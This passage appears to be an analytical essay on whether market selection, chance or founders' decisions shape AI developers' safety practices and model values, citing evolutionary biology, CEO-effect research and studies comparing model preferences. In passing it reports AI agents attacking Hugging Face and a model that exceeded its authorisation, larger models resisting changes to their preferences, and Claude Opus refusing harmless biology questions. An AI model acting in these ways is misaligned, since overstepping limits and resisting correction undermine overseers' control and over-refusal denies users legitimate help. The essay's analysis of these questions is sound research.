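A developer could test for selection among versions of its own model by randomly giving some customers a version that asks for permission and others a version that doesn't. Both versions would have the same capability, capital and distribution, so hitchhiking on those advantages could not explain a difference in renewals. If asking raised the share of customers who renew from 50% to 52%, the developer would need about 10,000 customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The experiment would show what those customers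 reward, but not what investors reward or how rivals would respond, and the developer might keep the results private.

Natural experiments could provide outside evidence. Suppose a regulator in one country requires A's models, but not its rivals', to ask for permission. If A's revenue then grows by 30% in that country and 40% elsewhere, while its rivals' revenue grows by 35% in both, the requirement seems to have left A's revenue in that country about 7% lower than it would have been. Something else that happened there at the same time may have caused the difference, so the same result in several countries would be much more convincing. A rule that applied to all five developers would be of little use, because it would remove the difference between them.

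Researchers can also look for direct evidence of why people chose one developer over another. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) makes a similar point about language, where knowing what a language-planning body did can be evidence of selection. For AI developers, the evidence could come from tenders, contracts, investors' memos and interviews with customers who switched. People do not always know or admit their reasons, so a contract that requires models to ask for permission is better evidence than a survey in which customers say they value being asked. If most customers who moved to A did so for its capability, and few knew whether its models ask for permission, hitchhiking would more likely explain why that habit spread.

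## How much do founders and leaders decide?

A habit can also spread or disappear without any reward from customers or investors, because the people who control a developer want it to. A founder's decision like this can move a field of five developers against the direction of competition, as drift can. Forecasters have to treat the two differently, because drift is random and people usually have reasons for what they decide.

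### Is a decision a kind of drift?

Beatty's (1984) and Millstein's (2002) accounts of selection and drift both concern which members of a population leave successors. When the head of developer C orders its models to ask for permission, all five developers survive and none replaces another, so her order is neither selection nor drift.

Leaders' choices among practices could still be called selection, with the practices as the competitors and the leaders as their environment. But then, as in dog breeding, which practices survive depends on what the leaders like, so the theory gives no reason to expect selfishness.

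In the mathematical models, the closest counterpart to a decision is a mutation, which also introduces a new variant into an existing lineage. Most models assume that mutations are equally likely in both directions, but decisions may lean one way. If decisions are rare enough for each new practice to take over or disappear before the next one arrives, the long-run odds in favour of a practice are

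(rate at which leaders adopt it / rate at which they drop it) × r^(N−1),

where r is the practice's relative fitness. Suppose careless developers have a 10% advantage over cautious ones. With five developers, caution is as common as carelessness in the long run if leaders adopt it 1.46 times as often as they drop it. With a hundred developers, they would have to adopt it about 12,500 times as often. If carelessness doubled a developer's fitness, the required ratio would be 16 even among five.

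Leaders can also make decisions so often that competition has no time to change the field between them. The mix of practices among developers then reflects only what leaders currently prefer. If each leader is equally likely to favour or reject a practice, and they decide independently, at least four developers in a field of five will make the same choice 37.5% of the time. In a field of a thousand, the share with the practice will be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

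### The founder effect

In biology, a founder effect is an accident of sampling that occurs when a few individuals start a new population. Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, an inherited form of dwarfism, is very rare in most places but much more common among the Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Geneticists trace it to one couple who arrived in 1744. The gene became common because the community had few founders, not because the couple chose to pass it on or because it helped their descendants.

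The same can happen when employees leave an AI company to start another. Suppose 10% of the original company's staff think that models should ask for permission, and five people leave for unrelated reasons. There is a 59% chance that none of the five holds this view. If one does, 20% of the new company holds it. The new company therefore cannot start with the same mix of views as the old one.

However, people often leave because of their views. If the five left after losing an argument about permission, all of them may hold the minority view, and chance would not explain why it is common in the new company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, so Anthropic's emphasis on safety is not a founder effect in the biological sense. The term better fits habits unrelated to why they left, such as how they organised research or wrote code.

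### Founding blueprints

Founders' choices matter more for a forecast if those choices outlast the founders. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) examined this in *The Road Taken*, a study of 100 high-technology firms in the San Francisco Bay Area, all in their first decade. They interviewed founders and others who had helped design the firms, and found that the founders' ideas about employment shaped how personnel management later developed.

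*Commitment Counts*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the project grew to 167 firms. The researchers compared founders' ideas about what ties employees to a firm, how to coordinate and control their work, and what to look for in hiring. From the answers they identified five blueprints, which slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list as commitment, engineering, star, bureaucracy and autocracy. A star firm hires the most talented people it can find and gives them a lot of autonomy, while an autocratic firm relies on close oversight.

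Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reports that changing a firm's blueprint disrupted its success and growth more than replacing the founding CEO with an outsider. A new CEO alone did not significantly raise the risk of failure, although the firm's share price grew more slowly for a time. If AI companies are similar, a founder's guidelines for a model could survive the founder's departure, and a successor who changed them might disrupt the company.

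The evidence does not show that changing a blueprint causes the damage, because firms already in trouble may be more likely to reorganise. Founders may also remember their original ideas differently once they know how the firm turned out. Nor do founders always choose a blueprint deliberately. The MIT slides allow for founders who have only an implicit model in mind. For example, a founder may carry over habits from her last employer without considering alternatives.

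### Managers who change firms

To separate leaders from their companies, Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed managers from one firm to another. They used data on large American firms from 1969 to 1999 and found just over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. The sample covers about 600 firms. For each policy, such as how much a firm invests, they estimated

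policy = year effect + firm effect + effect of circumstances + manager effects + error.

If a manager works at only one firm throughout, nobody can tell her effect from the firm's. If she works at two firms and investment rises at each when she arrives, she may be the reason. The table shows how much of the variation the equation explains without managers, with CEOs, and with CEOs, finance chiefs and other top executives, adjusted for the number of variables.

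| Policy or result | Without managers | With CEOs | With all top executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Research spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |

The increases look small partly because the firm effects already explain so much. Managers account for 5 of the 9 percentage points left unexplained for investment, but only 2 of 61 for debt. Most of the increase for acquisitions comes from chief operating officers and division heads rather than CEOs. At an AI developer, the head of safety training may likewise affect a model's habits more than the CEO does.

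Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured managers' causal effect on firms, because firms do not choose managers at random. A board that wants to buy other companies may hire someone known for acquisitions. The firm's policy then changes when she arrives, but the board had already decided on the change.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared two kinds of CEO departure. When a CEO left for reasons outside the firm's control, such as a death, the firm's policies afterwards changed no more than usual. When the departure was related to the firm's situation, they changed more than usual, especially if the board probably had many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues also found no sign that managers bring a style to their next employer, and they consider the standard statistical test for such styles inappropriate.

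So boards may decide more than the managers they hire. But if a few board members pick a leader because they want a certain policy, that is still a deliberate choice by the people in control. Competition would explain the choice only if any board in the same position would have wanted the same policy.

### How much of a CEO's record is luck?

Studies usually attribute around 15% of the variation in firms' performance to CEOs, but in 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza argued that most of this is due to chance. He measured a CEO effect of 17.7% in real data on return on assets. He then replaced the returns with random numbers but kept the same firms, years and CEOs. No CEO could have influenced random numbers, yet the measured CEO effect still averaged 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% of the variation could be clearly distinguished from chance.

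Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test and got 18.0% with real data and 11.0% with random data. The random data give 11.0% because a CEO who serves for only a few years will have an average above or below the firm's overall average even if every yearly result is random. In n random results, k additional variables explain about k/n of the variation on average. Quigley and Graffin have 20,348 yearly results for 3,627 CEOs at 1,399 firms, so the CEOs add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 variables, and 2,228/20,348 is about 11%.

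Adjusting for the number of variables, as Bertrand and Schoar do, removes this artefact and gives a CEO effect of 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. Quigley and Graffin use multilevel modelling, which is designed for CEOs grouped within firms and firms within industries, and find an effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data. Fitza's subtraction also removes too much, because his artificial data is entirely random, while only about half of the variation in real returns is unexplained.

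In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza argues that, whatever the method, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance under more realistic assumptions about luck. His original random numbers were independent, but real luck can last for years. For example, a CEO may inherit a successful product or a lawsuit from her predecessor.

Quigley and Graffin concede that they have not ruled out luck that coincides with a CEO's tenure. They expect it to cancel out over many CEOs, because it can make a distinctive CEO look ordinary as easily as it can make an ordinary one look distinctive. But the CEO effect measures variation, and such luck increases variation. Suppose half of all CEOs raise the return on assets by 2 percentage points and the other half lower it by 2, so the variance is 4. Suppose also that luck lasts for a CEO's whole tenure and is equally likely to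 add or subtract 1 point. Half of the CEOs then deviate from the average by 3 points and half by 1, and the variance rises to (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

Quigley and Graffin are therefore right about the statistical artefact, but Fitza's point about lasting luck still stands. Leaders' true effect on performance could be between close to zero and about a fifth.

### Choices instead of results

A model's values are more like something a company chooses than a result it achieves, so studies of companies' choices are more relevant. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) examines corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that go beyond the law and benefit people other than the owners. It attributes about 30% of the variation in two sets of ratings to CEOs. The figure is similar for policies on employees, the environment, human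 rights and three other areas.

Wernicke and colleagues chose this subject because they consider social responsibility a deliberate decision that chance does not affect. That seems too strong, since the ratings may contain errors and chance can influence who becomes CEO. Their method also tends to produce high figures. Suppose a firm scores 5 under its first CEO, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. Wernicke and colleagues would credit the second CEO with 5 points, her improvement over her predecessor, while conventional methods would credit her with 1, the difference between her score and the firm's average of 9. When other researchers applied this technique to return on assets, they attributed 38.5% of the variation to CEOs, much more than conventional methods did with the same data.

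Still, the estimate for social responsibility stays about the same for CEO changes that had outside causes. This differs from what Fee and colleagues found for other company policies, perhaps because firms give their leaders more freedom over values than over finance. If the same is true of AI developers, the person in charge could considerably affect whether models ask for permission or flatter their users.

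AI leaders may also have more power than the CEOs in these studies, most of whom ran large, established companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI, which he founded, so their boards can't easily overrule them.

### Founders from the same few organisations

The heads of AI developers know one another, and several used to work together, so they can't be treated as independent in the way that most leaders in a study of hundreds of firms can. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015. Earlier that year, Altman had suggested that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good if Google was not the first, according to emails from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's first research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google.

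In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei had also worked at Google. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. In 2025 Meta appointed Shengjia Zhao, another former OpenAI researcher, as chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Some developers have origins outside these companies, such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

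Shared origins make it more likely that leaders decide alike. If c is the correlation between any two leaders' decisions, N leaders produce as much variation in the field as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × c)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, five leaders count as 2.5. Adding developers helps little if the newcomers share the same background, because even a thousand leaders would count as only four. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI developers, and it surely varies from one question to another. On an issue that caused a split, such as how cautious to be, former colleagues may even differ more than strangers would.

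Founders are more likely to agree on what they never argued about. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started from the belief that powerful AI is coming and that their founders should help build it instead of leaving it to others. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Someone who thinks that nobody should build such systems is unlikely to found a company that does. Competition between the developers cannot remove this belief, because they all hold it.

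### Would competition have forced the same choice?

Leaders may only appear to decide. If a pause would ruin a company, its head will probably not order one, and if she does, the board or the investors may replace her with someone who cancels it. Competition would then work through founders' decisions, and a forecaster could ignore who the leaders are.

OpenAI's history provides some support for this. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had formal control but could not enforce a decision that staff and investors opposed, though the dispute was not simply about safety or profit.

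Even where leaders can be replaced, replacing them takes time. If a leader who resists commercial pressure has a 10% chance of losing her post each year, she has a 73% chance of still holding it after three years. That may be long enough for her decisions to matter, because AI changes so quickly. A founder who controls the votes has little reason to fear being removed.

We can check the objection against individual decisions. If it is right, we should expect leaders to mostly follow commercial pressure, and those who don't to lose money or their jobs.

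### Anthropic's pause pledge

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next, more capable models. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Under an earlier version of the policy, the CEO and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes and the board approved them, so a small group could change it.

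This decision fits the objection best. There was commercial pressure to drop the pledge, and the new condition refers directly to competitors. OpenAI had similarly announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

But Anthropic had kept the pledge for more than two years and still become one of the leading developers. A pledge to pause does little harm to a developer until it requires a pause, so past competition could hardly have selected against it. Anthropic's leaders acted on what they expected competition to do. Leaders with different expectations could have kept the pledge, at least until it began to harm the company.

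### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, by contrast, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026) that Altman pledged to match the commitment and that Musk wrote "Dario is right", though this did not commit xAI to do the same.

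Market selection cannot explain why OpenAI became the second developer to make the commitment, because Altman copied Anthropic's promise before customers had time to reward Anthropic for it. The direct commercial incentives also seem to weigh against making the commitment, since evaluators slow down work and could leak secrets.

Political pressure also supports the objection. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a US senator had opened an inquiry. A voluntary commitment might have helped the companies avoid or influence stricter rules. Yet Zuckerberg faced the same political pressure and responded differently. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

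Two weeks later the difference had narrowed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it is weak evidence of what the companies will do. But it shows how a government can get the leading American developers to make the same promise at once, without any of them gaining or losing customers.

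### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI faced immediate pressure to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the report on Astra, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors (Reuters, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, September 2026). Two days after the report, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, although it restricted access at first.

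The decision therefore went against short-term competitive pressure, but a leader who cared only about profit might have made the same choice. Few companies want an agent that exceeds its authority, and a second incident like the attack on Hugging Face could have hurt OpenAI's business far more than a delay. A delay that continued after customers began to leave would be better evidence that OpenAI's leaders put safety first.

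### Grok's instructions

The changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot, are the hardest to attribute to competition. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation. If so, the change was not a founder's decision, but a single edit was still enough to change how a leading chatbot answered its users.

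xAI approved the next change to Grok's instructions. In June 2025 Musk complained about Grok's answers and sources and promised to fix them. In July Grok's published instructions included a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the line and apologised.

It is hard to see what commercial pressure would have led xAI to add that line. Some users may have wanted a less cautious chatbot, but advertisers and business customers tend to avoid such controversy, and no other leading developer is known to have copied the instruction. The line's removal fits the objection better, because the public reaction put pressure on xAI to drop it.

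The penalty was mild, however. Less than a week after the scandal, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as its contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Musk kept control, and xAI was still releasing new versions of Grok more than a year later.

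## Do models from different developers come to share the same values?

If xAI's leaders can change Grok's character with one line of instructions, models from different developers could stay different as long as their leaders want different things. Strong competition would instead push all models towards whatever values succeed, regardless of the values they started with. Researchers could therefore look for selection by checking whether models from different developers become more alike. Biologists have tested for selection this way in bacteria, and they could repeat the experiment as often as they liked.

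### Adaptation, chance and history

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, six from each of two strains that differed only in a neutral marker. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes the routine. Each population lives in its own flask with a limited supply of glucose. Every day the team moves 1% of the cells to fresh medium, where they multiply a hundredfold over about 6.7 generations. The team also freezes samples so it can restart a population from an earlier point. By the time Lenski wrote, the populations had passed 66,000 generations. These bacteria do not exchange genes, so two populations cannot become alike by copying each other.

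Travisano, Mongold, Bennett and Lenski used the twelve populations in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995). They took one bacterium from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each, and grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. They measured the bacteria before and after, which allowed them to split the outcome into three parts:

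- Adaptation is the change in the average of all the populations.
- Chance is the variation among populations that have the same founder.
- History is the variation among the founders' groups, beyond what chance would produce.

The table illustrates the method with invented numbers for three founders and two traits.

| | Founder 1 | Founder 2 | Founder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait X before | 2 | 5 | 8 |
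| Trait X after, in three populations each | 9, 10, 11 | 9, 10, 11 | 9, 10, 11 |
| Trait Y before | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Trait Y after, in three populations each | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |

The average of trait X doubles from 5 to 10 and the founders' differences in it disappear, so adaptation has erased the effect of history. Trait Y still averages 5, and the founders' differences in it persist. Chance adds the same small spread to both traits.

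In the real experiment, fitness was much like trait X. The twelve founders differed in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants were about equally fit. Cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, was closer to trait Y, and chance and history affected it much more. A second experiment in the same paper found the same contrast.

A population's history can still affect its fitness after it has evolved in a new environment. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) tracked 192 populations of *E. coli*. They came from four natural strains, each used unchanged and with one of three added mutations, and evolved in four environments, with three populations for every combination. After 2,000 generations, gains in fitness still depended on both the original strain and the added mutation, though only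 the added mutations had predictable effects.

### The bacteria that ate citrate

The medium in Lenski's flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it and grew several times as large. The other eleven populations, kept in the same medium, did not evolve this ability.

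Lenski's group then restarted that population from its frozen samples. Citrate users appeared again, but only from later samples, so some earlier mutation must have made the change more likely. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* uses the word *contingency* for cases where a mutation helps only if certain others came before it. Another team later obtained citrate users within weeks by selecting for them directly, which suggests that the long wait in Lenski's experiment was partly due to weak selection for the intermediate steps.

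Using citrate gave bacteria a large advantage, yet the ability did not become common across the flasks. Lineages therefore converge on a trait closely linked to success only if they can all develop it. Suppose models can reliably ask for permission before irreversible steps only after their developer has built a way to recognise those steps. If only A and B have built one, the absence of the habit in other developers' models is weak evidence about whether customers want it. Blount and colleagues (2018) add in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that selection becomes less able to produce convergence as lineages accumulate differences.

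### What to expect of language models

By analogy, developers' models should converge on traits that the market rewards strongly and that every developer can achieve, such as writing code that works. Traits that hardly affect revenue should continue to reflect their origins. Values probably fall between these two cases, because customers notice some of them, such as a tendency to refuse requests, but never encounter others.

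The analogy has limits. Each flask holds hundreds of millions of bacteria, so selection there can act on advantages far too small to matter among five developers. All 36 populations also faced the same conditions, whereas each developer chooses its own criterion for which models to keep. Finally, Travisano and colleagues knew where every population had started, while researchers who compare finished language models see only the equivalent of the table's "after" rows.

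### Do preferences converge?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model repeatedly chose between two of them, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option is counted as indifferent between them.

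They then estimated how much each model values each outcome. In their statistical model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the spread of that utility from one choice to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time.

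Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists of different models point in the same direction. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities. The researchers call this *utility convergence* and suspect that it comes from training on overlapping data.

Some of the convergence may come from the measurement, because weaker models answer less consistently. Random error multiplies the true correlation between two models by √(R₁ × R₂), where R is the share of the variation in each model's scores that is not error. Suppose the true correlation between any two models is 0.9. Two small models with R = 0.5 would show a correlation of 0.45, and two large ones with R = 0.95 would show 0.86. Values would seem to converge with size even if they were equally similar at every size. The paper's results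 make this a serious possibility, since larger models gave more decisive answers and contradicted themselves less.

One of the researchers, Dan Hendrycks, had predicted that selection would make AI selfish. The team tested something close to this prediction by asking whether models prefer outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiply. In this test, which the team calls preliminary, the correlation between models' preferences and such outcomes was moderate, above 50% for some models. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed, but more opposed to gaining power by coercion. Some of these preferences may look selfish, but models could have learned them from human writing, without any competition between developers.

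*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found an even closer match. It gave ten leading models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and counted how often each model's choices favoured each of ten basic values. The models' value profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, while people's profiles varied widely.

Models with similar totals may still make different individual decisions. Suppose two dilemmas both set safety against kindness. If one model chooses safety in the first and kindness in the second, and another does the reverse, their totals are identical even though they disagreed both times. The dilemmas may also offer attractive options for some values more often than for others, which would shift all profiles toward those values. People faced the same imbalance and still differed more than the models did, which partly addresses this concern. But a person who answers fewer dilemmas than a model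 would have a noisier profile, so a fair comparison needs people and models to answer the same number.

### River metaphors

Open questions leave more room for differences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 prompts with no single correct answer. They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same slogan about success and wealth, and DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models shared whole phrases in their advertisements for phone cases.

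Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same question are similar because they share a topic, format and tone. They used 43 of the original models to measure the similarity of answers that express different ideas.

| Answers compared | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
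| To the same prompt, with different ideas according to a language model | 0.70 | 20% |
| To the same prompt, in different clusters of embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |

Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers from the same model exceeded a similarity of 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the new baseline, so a real effect remains for repeated answers by one model. But for answers from different models, the lower end of the similarity range, 0.71, is about what different ideas produce.

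Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures has a similar problem. They found that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, a random 50 of the 1,250 answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to full separation than to full mixing, though nobody knows what number to expect from 25 people.

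The strongest evidence of convergence comes from a study in which Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of the older answers from 43 open-weight models. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tested, so other topics would probably show less convergence.

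This is the opposite of what cell size would lead us to expect. Customers are unlikely to change developers over a metaphor, yet models from different developers choose the same one. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply be reproducing their training text. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Selection within each developer could also contribute if the people who rate answers prefer familiar images. Competition between developers is the least plausible of these explanations.

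### Political agreement, with exceptions

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that all nine leaned the same way on eight of them. If each model leaned at random, all nine would agree on only one issue in 256, so we would expect almost no such agreement among 24 issues. We would expect about eight if each model independently took the more common side of each issue 89% of the time. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) likewise found all its models to be economically left-wing and socially liberal, and suggests that they draw on similar training data.

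DeepSeek's model was the main exception among the nine models. It consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while most of the others opposed them. Models can therefore agree on eight issues and still differ sharply on another where a developer or its government cares about the answer.

### Where developers' models part ways

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of differences between models. The researchers looked for situations that are not settled by *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write more than 410,000 requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud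 will definitely halve costs.

Zhang and colleagues gave 300,000 requests to twelve models: five of Anthropic's Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

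When the models disagreed, the values they expressed more often varied by developer: ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity for Claude models, efficiency and professional excellence for OpenAI's models, and emotional depth and critical thinking for Gemini and Grok. Other values, such as business effectiveness, did not divide clearly by developer, although some models expressed them 4.5 times as often as others.

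This is consistent with the near-perfect correlations in *Knowing But Not Doing*. That study adds up choices over thousands of dilemmas, while Zhang and colleagues searched for requests on which models disagree and compared priorities only within those. Two models can have almost the same overall profile and still differ in a minority of hard cases. Zhang and colleagues also relied heavily on Claude, which supplied the list of values, wrote many of the requests and scored the answers, so the models' characters might look somewhat different with another judge.

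### Between developers and between versions

If developers influence their models' values, models from the same developer should resemble each other more than models from different developers. Zhang and colleagues report how many requests produced high disagreement within various groups of models, after removing near-duplicates.

| Models compared | Requests with high disagreement |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 43,960 |
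| Five OpenAI models | 26,295 |
| Five Claude models | 20,790 |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 21,953 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 10,160 |
| Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet | 9,245 |

Versions from one developer clearly disagree a lot, but dividing 20,790 by 43,960 doesn't show that half of all disagreement occurs within a developer. The cut-off for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5. When a single model differs from the rest, it must be four points away to reach the cut-off in a group of five, but six points away in a group of twelve. The count for all twelve therefore leaves out many cases in which only one model differed from the rest.

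The value priorities allow a better comparison. If the ten models were independent and their developers made no difference, the probability that all five Claude models would express a given value more often than all five OpenAI models, or all five less often, would be 2/252, or 0.8%. Across 26 categories of values, we would expect 0.2 such separations. Zhang and colleagues found clear separations for many categories, far more than chance would produce.

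But the ten models are not independent, because successive versions from one developer belong to the same lineage. They are evidence that a lineage keeps its character from version to version, but they don't show how that character arose. For that question, the sample size is four lineages, two of which have just one model each.

Evidence from other tasks is similar. According to *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), Jukiewicz had 18 models grade more than 6,000 programming assignments. Models from the same developer graded alike, but full-size models differed substantially from their "mini" and "nano" versions. In some respects, therefore, a developer's smallest model can differ more from its largest than from a rival's model.

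### Similar models without selection

Similar outcomes in Lenski's flasks pointed to selection because the populations evolved separately. AI developers, however, train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can have similar values before any customer has used them. Developers also use similar methods, training models first to predict the next word and then on ratings of helpfulness. Raters at different companies may reward the same polite and cautious answers.

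Copying also makes models similar, whether it happens through staff changing employers or distillation from a rival's outputs. Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek's model and one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, near the top of their range. That would fit OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs, but DeepSeek's model was just as close to one of Alibaba's (0.82), and GPT models tended to resemble every other developer's. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but don't determine which is responsible.

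Models built from the same base model resemble each other in ways researchers can measure. During training, developers often score answers with a *reward model*, which they build from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each reward model was given a question about values and scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much any two reward models differed in their rankings of these answers.

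The differences in preference for particular moral concepts were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the base model made no difference. This effect of the base model is the closest counterpart to the history term in the bacterial experiment. It was still detectable after teams had trained the models further for their own purposes. However, the teams did not choose their base models at random, so part of the effect may come from other habits of teams that prefer Gemma or Llama.

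Showing that competition made models' values similar would require models that started out different, did not copy each other, and moved toward the same values after customers rewarded those values. A single comparison of finished models cannot show this. Finding that the models are very similar does not help either, since a shared ancestor can make models more alike than selection would.

Similarity between models matters for safety whatever its cause. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of training a dangerous flaw into its models. If the five chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one developer has the flaw, but almost no chance that all five do. If the flaw comes from something they all share, the chance that any developer has it is only 10%, but then all five have it and nobody can switch to a rival's model to avoid it.

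### Different models without drift

Differences between models are equally ambiguous. Some are deliberate, because leaders approve different specifications, while others result from a safeguard that a developer adds to only one model. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had given Opus a filter against biological weapons. Someone who saw only the answers might have mistaken this for a random difference.

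Law and customers can also lead developers to build models with different values. A Chinese company has to consider Chinese censorship rules, which are enough to explain DeepSeek's answers without appealing to chance. If one developer sells mainly to banks and another to people who want entertainment, selection itself could favour caution in the first developer's models and boldness in the second's. This would be like growing half the populations in the bacterial experiment on maltose and the other half on another sugar.

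Zhang and colleagues offer a clue to which differences between models are not deliberate. OpenAI's five models are all supposed to follow the same published specification. Three AI judges found that all five complied with it in 76% of randomly chosen requests, but in only 18% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. The share in which all five failed to comply rose from 1.1% to 5.1%. In many of these cases, the specification's principles conflicted or its wording allowed several readings, whereas the models mostly agreed where it was clear.

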